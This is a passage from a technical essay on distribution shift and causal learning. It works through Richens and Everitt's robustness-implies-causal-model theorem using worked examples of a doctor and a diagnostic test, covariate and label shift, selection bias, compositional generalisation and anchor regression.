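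The shift in the sepsis example, where the new hospital had different monitors, meets most of these criteria. The variables and the patients' physiology stay the same. If the monitors read a constant amount too high, the change is a translation, which is local. The best policy changes because the alarm thresholds have to move. But the program had no information about the shift and no way to infer it. A program that adjusted correctly when told about the monitors would have shown that it treats a reading as an effect of the patient's condition rather than a cause.

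### Regret and accuracy

The theorem is about regret, whereas evaluations usually report accuracy or error. For the doctor, expected utility is the same thing as accuracy, so

accuracy = best achievable accuracy − regret

A shift can change either term on the right. If the laboratory reverses a tenth of its results, the doctor's accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. Treating nobody would score 80%, so treating positives is still the best policy and the regret is zero. Accuracy falls only because the problem has become harder.

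The opposite happened when the disease rate fell to 0.05 and the doctor's accuracy stayed at 90%. The regret can be much larger with a poor test. Suppose the test is positive for 60% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, and half of a clinic's patients are sick. Treating positives is the best policy there and is right 60% of the time. If the disease rate drops to 5%, an evaluation would show no loss of accuracy, but treating nobody would now be right 95% of the time, so regret rises from 0 to 0.35. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't limit regret, although high accuracy does, because regret can't exceed the error rate when accuracy is the utility.

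Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that the difference affects which model one should choose. In their example, a quantity is always 0.1 in one environment and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. One must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as the estimate for both environments, and the loss is the squared error.

| Estimate | Loss, constant environment | Loss, random environment | Worst loss | Worst regret |
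|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6 because the loss in the random environment dominates the comparison, even though no estimate could bring that loss below 0.25. Regret removes this noise by subtracting the best achievable loss in each environment, and it favours 0.3. Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case in which minimising the worst loss arguably gives the better choice, so regret is not always the right way to pick a model.

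Their regret compares a model with the best one in a chosen class, here the two estimates. Richens and Everitt compare the model with the best policy of any kind that uses the same observations. By that standard, the estimate 0.3 has a regret of 0.04 in both environments, since the ideal estimates are 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other. In practice we rarely know the best achievable performance in a new environment. Training a second model on data from that environment gives a lower bound on that performance, and therefore on the regret.

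Agarwal and Zhang look for one predictor that works well in every environment in a set. Such a predictor can have zero regret in all of them only if the same policy is best in each, in which case no decision has to change between environments. This robustness is useful but reveals little about the environment's mechanisms. The exception is a predictor whose inputs contain evidence of the shift, because one fixed rule can then behave differently in different environments.

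Average regret can also be low even when regret after a rare observation is high. *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* notes that the proof of Theorem 2 implicitly requires regret to be small after each possible observation, not just on average. If only 2% of test results are positive, a doctor could make the wrong decision after every positive result and lose at most 0.02 overall. We would then learn nothing reliable about the test from the doctor's decisions after positive results.

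### Few large changes or many small ones

How often real shifts leave mechanisms in place is partly an empirical matter. Schölkopf and colleagues expect small changes to affect only a few mechanisms, which is known as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. They base this on the idea that mechanisms are independent, so changing one doesn't alter the others or give information about them. For example, the fall in the clinic's disease rate changes only one of the causal factors, but in the non-causal order P(X=1), P(Y=1|X=1) and P(Y=1|X=0) all change.

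This contrast can help identify the graph. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) compares candidate graphs by how many mechanisms would have to change between environments. It proves that its method finds the whole causal structure with high probability, assuming that these changes are sparse. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), an analysis of social surveys, also assumes sparsity, using a prior that gives each mechanism only a small chance of changing in a new domain. Some restriction is necessary because learning is impossible if the environment can change arbitrarily.

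Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, start from the opposite assumption, that many small random changes affect every part of the distribution. Their example is a replication study, in which a second team follows the same protocol but differs from the first in countless minor ways. In their model, one divides the possible cases into m cells of equal probability, multiplies the probability of each cell by an independent random positive weight, and rescales the total to 1. The average of any quantity then shifts by an approximately normal amount, with a standard deviation of s times the quantity's own standard deviation. The strength s is the relative spread of the weights divided by √m. For a conditional probability, the standard deviation of the shift is about

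s × √( P(Y=1|X=x) × P(Y=0|X=x) / P(X=x) )

With 400 cells and weights whose standard deviation equals their mean, s = 0.05. Every mechanism in the clinic would then change, with the disease rate typically moving by 2 percentage points, the share of sick people who test positive by 3.4, and the share of healthy people who test positive by 1.7. The chance of disease after a positive result would move by about 4.5 points, but the doctor should stop treating only if it fell by more than 19 points, from 69% to below 50%. That is more than four standard deviations, so the old policy almost always remains the best.

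Robustness to dense shifts of this size would therefore be very little evidence of what the doctor knows. A full description of such a shift would list new probabilities for everything, so the doctor would need no prior knowledge. A vague description, such as "everything has changed slightly", gives the doctor no reason to act differently. Stronger dense shifts could change the best policy, but the doctor could still work out that policy from a complete description alone. The random weights are also always greater than zero, so events that were possible before remain possible. The model therefore excludes a test that gets stuck at positive, because such a test can never give a negative result.

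Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested the random model on gene activity in 44 human tissues, treating each tissue as a shifted version of the others. They measured how strongly the activity of 1,000 random pairs of genes varied together. Between some tissues these measurements followed a straight line, which explained 71% of the variation in one comparison but only 2% in another. The model predicts such lines because it describes the similarity of two distributions by the same number whatever one measures. In a second test, they predicted incomes in other US states from Californian data, adding increasing amounts of data from Puerto Rico. The error rose when they reweighted individual people, which assumes a fixed P(Y|X), but stayed low when they gave each of the two datasets a single weight. The income result is evidence against a fixed P(Y|X), but a large change in one mechanism could also have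 produced it.

The gene data do not rule out sparse changes either. A few regulating genes can affect thousands of others, so a small number of changed mechanisms could look like a dense shift to someone who measures only the effects. Schölkopf and colleagues' prediction is about the causal factorisation, so testing it requires knowing the causal variables. The two assumptions can also hold together. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, allow any change in the inputs and assume that many small shocks alter the relation between the inputs and the outcome.

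The two hypotheses differ in what one can infer from a visible change in the inputs. If the inputs cause the outcome and mechanisms change independently, a change in P(X) gives no information about whether P(Y|X) has changed. In the random model, the same strength s governs both changes, so one can estimate from the inputs alone how far P(Y|X) has probably moved, though not in which direction. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) applies this model to studies repeated at several sites. If the model holds there, researchers could use visible differences between the participants at each site to judge how well a result will carry over.

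## Covariate shift, label shift and selection

Covariate shift keeps P(Y|X) fixed, and label shift keeps P(X|Y) fixed. These standard definitions, also given in Michel (2021), *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift*, do not involve causes. Richens and Everitt use "covariate shift" differently. In their main example, the labels cause the features, as the disease causes the test result, and the shift is an intervention on the features. Such an intervention generally changes P(Y|X), so it is not a covariate shift in the standard sense.

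### Two meanings of covariate shift

Suppose the share of positive tests at the clinic rises from 26% to 50%. If this is a covariate shift in the standard sense, a positive result still means a 69.2% chance of disease and a negative result a 2.7% chance. The disease rate must then be 0.5 × 0.692 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.36. The test must also be positive for 0.346/0.360 = 96% of the sick and 0.154/0.640 = 24% of the healthy, up from 90% and 10%. When the disease causes the test result, both mechanisms (the disease rate and the test's error rates) therefore have to change, by exactly the amounts that keep the chance of disease given each result fixed.

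A change to the test alone could not produce this shift, because the disease rate would stay at 0.2. If p is the share of positive results, a fixed P(Y|X) then requires 0.692p + 0.027(1 − p) = 0.2, and the only solution is the old value, p = 0.26. A change to a test with more than two possible results could produce the shift, but only if the probability of each result changed by the same factor for the sick and the healthy.

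Suppose instead that a fault makes a random 32.4% of results positive, whatever they would have been. This is a mixture of do(X=1) and no change, and it also brings the share of positives to 50%. Only 37% of patients with positive results are now sick, so the doctor should treat nobody, and the old policy has a regret of 0.127. If the test result caused the disease, rather than the reverse, P(Y|X) would be the mechanism of Y and the fault would not change it. The same intervention would then be a covariate shift, and the doctor should keep treating positives.

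The table compares these cases with a label shift that produces the same share of positives. In every row except the first, half of the results are positive.

| | Disease rate | Positive among the sick | Positive among the healthy | Sick among positives | Sick among negatives | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clinic | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.692 | 0.027 | treat positives |
| Standard covariate shift | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.692 | 0.027 | treat positives |
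| Faulty test, Y → X | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.373 | 0.027 | treat nobody |
| Label shift | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.100 | treat positives |

Selection easily produces the second row, which looks contrived as a pair of interventions. Of every 100 patients, 26 test positive and 74 test negative. If the clinic keeps all 26 and sends home 48 of the 74, the remaining records have exactly the row's proportions. *TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds covariate and label shifts this way when generating synthetic tables to train a prediction model. It keeps the causal graph and all its mechanisms fixed, and samples rows by their features for covariate shift or by their labels for label shift. Interventions are a separate step in the procedure. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) also treats both shifts as biased sampling, with weights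 that depend only on the inputs or only on the outcome. So when the outcome causes the inputs, selection is the most natural source of a standard covariate shift, but Richens and Everitt exclude selection from their theorem.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Whether P(Y|X) should stay the same when P(X) changes depends on which variable is the cause. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) applies the assumption of independent mechanisms to this question. For example, genetic sequences differ between species, but the process by which cells splice them may have changed little during evolution. A model that predicts splicing from the sequence predicts an effect from its cause, so it might also work for a new species.

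In handwritten digit recognition, by contrast, the label causes the input, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Here P(Y|X) depends on how common each digit is, and Schölkopf and colleagues recommend estimating P(X|Y) first and then applying Bayes' rule. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), many classifiers work in this "anticausal" direction, predicting a cause from its effects.

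In an anticausal problem, a change in P(X) may come from a change in P(Y) or in P(X|Y), and the doctor could not tell which from the share of positive results alone. The 2012 paper sketches ways to distinguish the two when the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise.

Some indirect evidence for the assumption comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a learner receives extra inputs without labels. If the inputs cause the outcome, P(X) should contain no information about P(Y|X), and the extra inputs should not help. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against other researchers' results on regression problems. The extra inputs reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets, where the outcome causes the inputs, but usually made little difference in the nine causal ones. Schölkopf and colleagues had to classify the datasets by judgement, though they did so before the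 analysis. Each dataset also involves only one distribution, so the comparison does not directly test whether mechanisms change independently.

### What an agent must know under covariate shift

Under a standard covariate shift, the best decision for each input stays the same. A doctor who treats the patients who test positive has zero regret whatever share of patients test positive. The doctor needs only associative knowledge, which here means knowing whether P(Y=1|X=x) is above or below one half for each x. The graphs Y → X and X → Y give the same values of P(Y|X), so we can't infer the direction of the arrow from the doctor's robustness.

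An agent that can use only simple rules may still have to adapt. Suppose sepsis affects 70% of patients with a low temperature, 10% of those with a normal temperature and 80% of those with a high one. A program can set only one cut-off and must sound its alarm either above or below it. In a hospital where 5% of temperatures are low, 75% normal and 20% high, the best rule is to sound the alarm for high temperatures, which is right for 85% of patients. In another hospital, where the shares are 40%, 50% and 10%, that rule is right for only 65% of patients, while an alarm for low temperatures is right for 75%. A program without the restriction would sound the alarm for both low and high temperatures in both hospitals.

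The restricted program needs more precise information about P(Y|X) than the unrestricted one, because it must weigh errors at one temperature against errors at another, but it does not need causal information. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that limited data has a similar effect. A learning algorithm may select a simple function that fits well where training inputs are common but poorly where new inputs are common.

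### Label shift and the doctor's thresholds

Label shift does change the best decision. If the disease rate is r and the test's error rates stay the same, the doctor should treat after a positive result when 0.9r > 0.1(1 − r), which means r > 0.1. After a negative result the condition is 0.1r > 0.9(1 − r), or r > 0.9. We could find these two thresholds by telling the doctor about different disease rates and observing the decisions. They determine the likelihood ratios of the test:

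P(X=1|Y=1) / P(X=1|Y=0) = (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9

P(X=0|Y=1) / P(X=0|Y=0) = (1 − 0.9)/0.9 = 1/9

Both equations hold only if the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, which are the true rates. A doctor who responds well to every known label shift has therefore learned P(X|Y).

We still cannot infer the direction of the arrow from the thresholds. We told the doctor that P(Y) had changed and P(X|Y) had not, and anyone who knows the joint distribution can calculate the best response from that description. A doctor who believed that the test result causes the disease would therefore find the same thresholds.

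When a shift is described as an intervention, the doctor has to work out how it affects the test results. Suppose an outbreak infects a random share m of patients before the visit, which is a mixture of do(Y=1) and no change. If the disease causes the test result, most of the newly infected test positive, so a patient who tests negative is still probably healthy until the disease rate reaches 0.9. This happens at m = 0.875, where the doctor starts treating patients who test negative. If the arrow is reversed, the outbreak does not affect the test results, and the probability of disease after a negative result is 0.027(1 − m) + m. This exceeds one half above m = 0.486, so the doctor switches there instead. The doctor's switching point now distinguishes the two graphs.

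### Selection as conditioning

When selection depends only on the disease, the remaining records can look like the result of a simple intervention. If half the sick people stay at home, the disease rate in the records falls to 11.1%. Curing a random four-ninths of all patients would produce the same records.

The difference between selection and intervention is clearer when selection depends on several variables. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) gives the example of a mechanic who sees only cars that failed to start. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter motor works. Suppose that 10% of cars have a flat battery and, independently, 10% have a broken starter. Of every 100 cars, 81 start, 9 have only a flat battery, 9 have only a broken starter and 1 has both faults. The mechanic sees the 19 that don't start. Of these,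 every car with a charged battery has a broken starter, compared with 10% of all cars.

Both parts' mechanisms are unchanged, and because neither part affects the other, changing them separately could not make them dependent. A mixture of hard interventions on both parts together could reproduce the mechanic's records, but describing that mixture, like listing the four shares of patients, would leave the agent nothing to work out for itself.

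The timing of an intervention also matters. If the mechanic charges every battery in the workshop, 9 of the 19 cars will start. If the owners had charged every battery the night before, only the 10 cars with broken starters would have come in, and none of them would start. Chen and colleagues show how to build an ordinary causal model of the selected cars that correctly predicts the effect of repairs in the workshop, but that model is generally wrong about interventions on the variables that determined the selection. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) finds the same difficulty in drug trials, where participants usually enrol because they already have the disease. Its graphical model therefore represents both the world where participants receive the drug and the world without the drug, where they were selected.

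To see what an agent must know in order to handle selection, suppose it is told the probability w(v) of keeping a case with values v. The distribution among the cases that remain is

P(v | kept) = P(v)w(v) / the sum over all v′ of P(v′)w(v′)

To use this formula, the agent needs the joint distribution P(v) but not the causal graph. The two graphs for the disease and the test agree on P(v), so a doctor could respond perfectly to every known selection rule without knowing which way the arrow points. Standard covariate and label shifts are special cases in which w depends only on the input or only on the outcome. (The formula cannot create cases that were absent before.) Robustness to any number of these shifts is therefore evidence of associative knowledge only. This is a reason to keep selection out of the theorem's class, separate from the fact that selection replaces no mechanism.

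Changes in selection between sites can nevertheless help researchers learn about the graph. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) proves that a change in selection generally alters the apparent mechanisms of every variable upstream of it, whereas a change in a hidden common cause alters only those of the variables it directly affects. For example, when the clinic selected patients by test result, both the disease rate and the test's error rates appeared to change. The paper's algorithm finds groups of variables whose mechanisms change together, and attributes a group's changes to selection if the group includes most of its members' ancestors. It correctly distinguished the two kinds of bias in cell-signalling data. The method assumes that real changes of mechanism are rare and independent. With only a disease and a test, it could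 not distinguish selection from a hidden cause of both, because the two would produce the same pattern.

### Inputs and combinations absent from training

The assumption that P(Y|X) stays fixed has no clear meaning for inputs that never occur in training. For example, data from a clinic that has never tested a child don't define P(Y|X) for children. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) identifies this as a flaw in existing bounds on error after a shift. The bounds include the average difference between the old and new labelling rules, but the old rule can be anything on inputs that occur only in the new distribution. A causal mechanism applies to such inputs because it specifies what would happen if they occurred, although the training data may not be enough to identify it.

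An important special case is a new combination of familiar features, such as a penguin in a desert for a system that has seen penguins only in snow. We can represent this as a hard intervention on the animal and the background that does not change the process that turns scenes into images. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, point out that the training images alone cannot determine the right response. Two image-generating processes may agree on every combination in the training data and differ on the rest, so some restriction on the process is necessary. They assume that the parts of a scene contribute separately to the image, apart from interactions of a limited polynomial form.

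Given this restriction, Brady and colleagues compare two ways of recovering a scene from an image: learning a decoder, which produces images from scenes, and inverting it, or learning an encoder, which goes directly from images to scenes. One can build the restriction into a decoder's architecture, but the equivalent restriction on an encoder depends on the geometry of images the learner has not seen. In experiments on synthetic images, encoders often failed on new combinations unless they had large-scale pretraining, while decoders improved the results without additional data. This fits the 2012 advice to first model the effect given the cause. It does not show that a decoder is necessary, since an encoder with the right restrictions would also work.

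*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations in basic settings. Models improved when the training data contained more diverse combinations, but not when it just contained more images.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that success on unseen combinations forces a particular structure inside the model. They consider a fixed encoder that turns each image into a vector, and linear classifiers that read off concepts such as shape and colour. Researchers train the classifiers on some of the combinations. The theorem requires that they then classify every combination correctly, and that training on any other permitted set of combinations would give the same probabilities. For k concepts with two values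 each, the permitted sets can be all those with just over half the combinations. Alternatively, each can consist of one starting combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. If the classifiers learn by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss, the vector for a combination c must be a sum with one term per concept:

z(c) = u₁(c₁) + … + uₖ(cₖ)

Different concepts must also change the vector in perpendicular directions. For example, if a red square is at (0, 0), a red circle at (3, 0) and a blue square at (0, 2), then a blue circle has to be at (3, 2).

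The proof relies on gradient descent approaching the classifier with the widest margin between the two classes. For the classifier to give the same probabilities after every permitted training set, all the training points must lie exactly on the margin. Changing the colour then cannot affect the score for shape, so changing the shape must add the same vector whatever the colour. Conversely, vectors with this structure are sufficient for success on all combinations.

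Uselis and colleagues found part of this structure in widely used image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Sums of this form explained about 40–60% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Models that fitted the form better were also more accurate on unseen combinations, but this correlation does not show that the structure caused the better accuracy. The theorem's requirement is also idealised, because in practice developers train an encoder once on one dataset.

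The theorem is about a model's internal representation, whereas Richens and Everitt's is about information that an observer could compute from behaviour. But the structure this theorem requires contains no arrows between concepts. A model could represent "penguin" and "snow" in perpendicular directions without any information about why penguins and snow occur together.

### Which data make adaptation possible

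When a learner receives new data after each shift, Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that all the data together must identify the causal model, because the learner computes its policies from the data and those policies determine an approximate causal model.

The learner cannot identify the graph for the disease and the test from the original clinic's records alone, but adding unlabelled data from a shifted environment can be enough. If the learner receives test results from a clinic where everyone is sick, the share of positives will be 90% if the disease causes the result and 26% if the result causes the disease. The learner can therefore infer the direction of causation without knowing any individual patient's condition, provided it knows that the intervention was on the disease.

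Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to covariate and label shifts requires identifying the causal relations between features and labels. This holds for the full set of local interventions on features and labels, but not for the standard definitions. Under those, the learner knows which conditional distribution stays fixed and doesn't need to discover the causal relations. In covariate shift, P(Y|X) is fixed, so the learner can estimate it from the original records and keep using it. In label shift, P(X|Y) is fixed, so the learner can calculate the new disease rate r from unlabelled results. If half the results are positive, then 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.5, and Bayes' rule gives the new policy.

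If that assumption is wrong, the unlabelled results may not show it. The faulty test also gives 50% positive results, so a learner who mistook the change for a label shift would go on treating patients who test positive, expecting 90% of them to be sick when only 37% were. A few labelled cases could expose the mistake. If the clinic checked ten patients who had tested positive, it would expect about nine to be sick after a label shift, but only about four if the test were faulty.

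## Shifts of limited strength or on few variables

The proof of Theorem 1 uses interventions on every variable upstream of the utility, including extreme ones such as making every patient sick. Most real shifts are milder and affect fewer variables. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of shifts must still have learned some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. They base this on Theorem 2, where some causal arrows can still be recovered under a looser regret bound, and leave smaller sets of shifts to future work. Theorem 2 is an imperfect guide to these cases because regret makes each probability somewhat less precise, while a missing intervention can leave a probability completely undetermined.

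Other work relaxes the theorem's conditions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related result for agents whose regret is low on average, even if it is sometimes high. *General agents contain world models* raises the possibility of a hierarchy in which different capabilities require different degrees of causal knowledge.

### Interventions on one variable

Suppose the doctor responds perfectly to every known intervention on the test, such as stuck or reversed results, but we can't ask about interventions on the disease. As before, the doctor stops treating positives once the laboratory reverses more than one result in eight, so we can infer that the test result does not cause the disease. But we can't recover the numbers in the model.

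To see why, imagine a second clinic where 35% of patients are sick and the test is positive for 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The table shows the number of patients in every 100.

| | Original clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive | 18 | 24.5 |
| Healthy, positive | 8 | 19.5 |
| Difference among positives | +10 | +5 |
| Sick, negative | 2 | 10.5 |
| Healthy, negative | 72 | 45.5 |
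| Difference among negatives | −70 | −35 |

The doctor treats a group of patients if it contains more sick people than healthy ones. Interventions on the test only move patients between the two groups. Since both differences in the second clinic are half those in the first, the best decisions are the same in both clinics under every such intervention, even if we hide the result. Levine calls the set of models consistent with an agent's behaviour the "identified set". Here it contains both clinics and infinitely many others.

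Outside knowledge can fill some of the gaps. If we already knew the disease rate and the share of sick people who test positive, we could calculate the share of healthy people who test positive from the switch at one in eight. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) lets an observer supply the known causes of some variables, which its algorithm then skips. The paper still assumes an agent that is optimal under all mixtures of local interventions.

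Interventions on the disease alone would reveal much more. Mixing do(Y=1) with do(Y=0) sets the disease rate, so it gives the same thresholds as label shift did, 0.1 and 0.9, and we can calculate the test's error rates from them. If the disease did not affect the test, both thresholds would be 0.5. We then hide the test result and mix do(Y=1) with no intervention. The doctor starts treating when do(Y=1) has a probability of 0.375, which implies that the original disease rate is 0.2. We can recover the whole model without intervening on the test because the utility depends directly on the disease.

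Limiting the strength of shifts can also remove information. If the laboratory never reverses more than a tenth of its results, the best policy never changes. A doctor who ignored every warning from the laboratory would have zero regret, and we would learn only that the switching point is above one in ten. This happens because the doctor has only two options. If an agent has to predict a quantity instead, even a tiny shift can change the best answer.

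### A linear example

Let X be the hours a student spends studying and Y the student's exam score, both measured relative to the average. Motivation, H, is hidden and affects both. An outside influence v, such as the school timetable, also changes the hours:

X = v + H

Y = βX + γH

Each extra hour of study raises the score by β, and each unit of motivation directly adds γ, which is unrelated to the error bound in Theorem 2. H and v are independent with mean zero and variances 1 and s. Adding v to the hours is a mixture of translations, so it belongs to the theorem's class of shifts, and s measures its strength.

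An agent sees X and predicts Y, and its utility is minus the squared error. The best linear prediction is bX, where b is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X:

b(s) = (β(s + 1) + γ) / (s + 1) = β + γ/(s + 1)

Suppose β = γ = 1. When s = 0, hours predict motivation exactly, so a student who studies an hour more scores 2 points higher, although the extra hour causes only 1 of those points. As the timetable varies more, hours predict motivation less well, and the best coefficient falls to 1.5 at s = 1 and 1.1 at s = 9. It approaches the causal value of 1 only as s grows without limit.

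For any coefficient b, the expected squared error is (β − b)²s + (β + γ − b)², which gives the following values:

| Coefficient | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 9 | s = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 25 |
| 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 1 (causal) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest possible error | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

If an agent must use one coefficient for all strengths up to 9, its worst error is smallest with 1.1. This coefficient is robust over that range but is not causal. From it, we can learn only that β + γ/10 = 1.1 in the environment. This is true if β = γ = 1, but also if β = 0 and γ = 11, in which case studying has no effect on the score.

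Now suppose the agent learns the strength of each shift and chooses the best coefficient for it. From its choices of 2 at s = 0 and 1.5 at s = 1, we get β + γ = 2 and β + γ/2 = 1.5, so β = γ = 1. A third strength would also give us the variance of H if we didn't know it. Small shifts are enough. At s = 0.1 the best coefficient is 1.909, which with the value at s = 0 also determines β and γ exactly. So the agent's choices under small known shifts are more informative than a single policy that tolerates large ones.

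The agent in this example never uses the causal coefficient, because doing so would give a regret of 1/(s + 1), which is positive at every finite strength. An agent can still need causal knowledge to work out how far its predictions should differ from the causal effect.

Small shifts are informative only if the agent adapts to them precisely. The regret of using b instead of b(s) is (s + 1)(b − b(s))². An agent that ignored the shift at s = 0.1 and kept the coefficient 2 would have a regret of only 0.009, so we could not tell from a regret bound of 0.01 whether it had adapted at all. With a bound of 0.0001, the choices at s = 0 and s = 0.1 would place γ between about 0.79 and 1.21. The choices at s = 0 and s = 9 would narrow this to between 0.985 and 1.015.

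Shifts in X also leave part of the causal graph undetermined, no matter how precisely the agent adapts. If the best coefficient were 1/(s + 1), we could conclude that studying does not affect scores. But we could not tell whether motivation raises both studying and scores or whether higher scores make students study more.

Another way to use adaptation as evidence of causal structure is to measure how fast a model learns from new data after a shift. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) compared models of a cause and its effect, and found that the model with the correct causal direction adapts much faster when the intervention is on the cause.

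### Unlimited shifts and invariance

The limit of 1 in the student example is an instance of a more general result in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018). The paper considers all shifts that change the inputs by any amount without acting directly on the outcome or changing how the inputs affect it. Over these shifts, the linear predictor with the causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case error. In the table above, the error of every coefficient other than 1 grows without bound as s increases.

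This result follows from a property called invariance, which the economist Trygve Haavelmo described in 1943. If a shift doesn't change an outcome's mechanism, the distribution of the outcome given its direct causes stays the same. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen used this property to look for causes. Their method tests whether the distribution of the outcome given each set of inputs is the same in all observed environments, then keeps only the inputs that belong to every set that passes. When the shifts are few or weak, many sets pass and may have no input in common. The method can therefore miss most causes, but it seldom reports a false one.

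Bühlmann describes an application to yeast, with 160 measurements of ordinary cells and 1,479 of strains with one gene deleted. Among 6,170 genes, the method found eight significant effects, six of which were true strong effects. Peters and colleagues had pooled all the deletions into one environment, which probably made the test less sensitive. Still, the result illustrates how few causal relations invariance across a limited set of shifts may establish, even when the shifts are real interventions.

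### Anchor regression

A predictor that guards against unlimited shifts can be needlessly inaccurate under moderate ones. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise. Their method needs training data with an "anchor", a variable A that affects the system but that nothing in the system affects, such as the experimental batch or time period. For the students, the anchor could be the school, if each school sets its own timetable. The method chooses b to minimise

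E[((I − P_A)(Y − Xb))²] + λ E[(P_A(Y − Xb))²]

Here Y − Xb is the prediction error, and P_A picks out the part of it that is linearly predictable from the anchor. If the anchor is a set of groups, this part is the average error in each group. I is the identity, so the first term contains the rest of the error. The parameter λ, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues call γ, sets the penalty on differences between groups.

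At λ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. At λ = 0 it places no penalty on errors that the anchor explains. As λ grows, it reduces those errors toward their minimum and approaches instrumental variables regression, a standard method for estimating causal effects. The limit is the causal coefficient if the anchor affects the outcome only through the inputs, is unrelated to the hidden causes, and varies the inputs in enough ways.

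Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the quantity anchor regression minimises equals the worst expected squared error over a bounded set of shifts. These shifts act in the same directions as the anchor did in training, and λ is the bound on their squared size relative to the anchor's variance. For example, if the timetables in the training data have a variance of 1, anchor regression with λ = 9 sets the students' coefficient to 1.1. This is the best choice for s = 9, even though the training data contain no shift that strong.

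In their own example, the anchor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

where H and the noise terms have variance 1. The coefficient is 2 at λ = 0, about 1.66 with least squares and 1 with instrumental variables. Rothenhäusler and colleagues then replace A with a constant 1.8, and none of the three turns out to be the best choice. With λ = 5 the coefficient is 1.29 and the expected squared error is 4.28, compared with 4.66 for least squares and 5 for the causal coefficient.

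The user must choose λ. Bühlmann suggests setting it to the expected strength of the shift, or leaving out some groups and choosing the value that gives the lowest worst-case error on them. If the variables are jointly normal, each λ also minimises a particular percentile of the expected squared error given the anchor. A λ of 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile.

One value of λ produces one predictor, which gives the same limited information as the coefficient 1.1. Running the method for every λ produces a policy oracle for shifts of different strengths. In the student example, any two values of λ are enough to calculate β and γ. The training data must therefore contain this causal information, which comes from the differences between schools. If the coefficient were the same for every λ, γ would be zero. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this constancy "anchor stability" and show that it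 allows the coefficients to be interpreted causally.

Their guarantee still holds when the anchor directly affects the outcome or the hidden variables. We can then no longer identify the causal coefficient, but it may also be the wrong one to use. Suppose the timetable's variance stays at 1 while the variance of motivation rises to h. The error of the causal coefficient is then h, which can grow without limit, while the error of the coefficient 2 stays at 1. The coefficient that guards against arbitrarily strong shifts in motivation is therefore 2, which mixes the effect of studying with that of motivation. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every strength of shift in the hidden variable.

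Which predictor is robust thus depends on which variables shift and by how much. Bühlmann calls what such methods find under these weaker assumptions a "diluted form of causality". If future shifts act in directions absent from the training data, those data may not determine the worst-case error. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) addresses this problem for bounded shifts.

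### Random actions in multi-agent demonstrations

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) tested how the strength of interventions during training affects neural networks that predict an environment's next state. The networks were trained on recordings of several expert agents acting together, which can be misleading because the agents coordinate. For example, if the car in the next lane always moves off when the light turns green, a network may treat that car's movement, rather than the light, as the reason to accelerate.

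To break up these patterns, Ghosh and colleagues made each agent act at random with probability q and otherwise follow its expert policy. This intervenes on the agents' actions but leaves the physics of the environment unchanged. The three simulated tasks were opening two doors in the right order, reaching goals without colliding, and passing one another in a narrow corridor. Ghosh and colleagues used a statistical procedure to estimate from the recordings which variables affect which others at later times. Most of the networks received the resulting graph as weights on their inputs, while one baseline type received no graph. They trained 1,240 models in total.

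As q increased, the estimated graph came closer to the true one in all three tasks. In the navigation task, this held with two, three and four agents. Ghosh and colleagues also tested the networks on agents following an adversarial policy far from the experts' behaviour. The networks' errors on this test fell as q increased, by up to a factor of 100 in navigation. Adding recordings without changing q made little difference to either measure.

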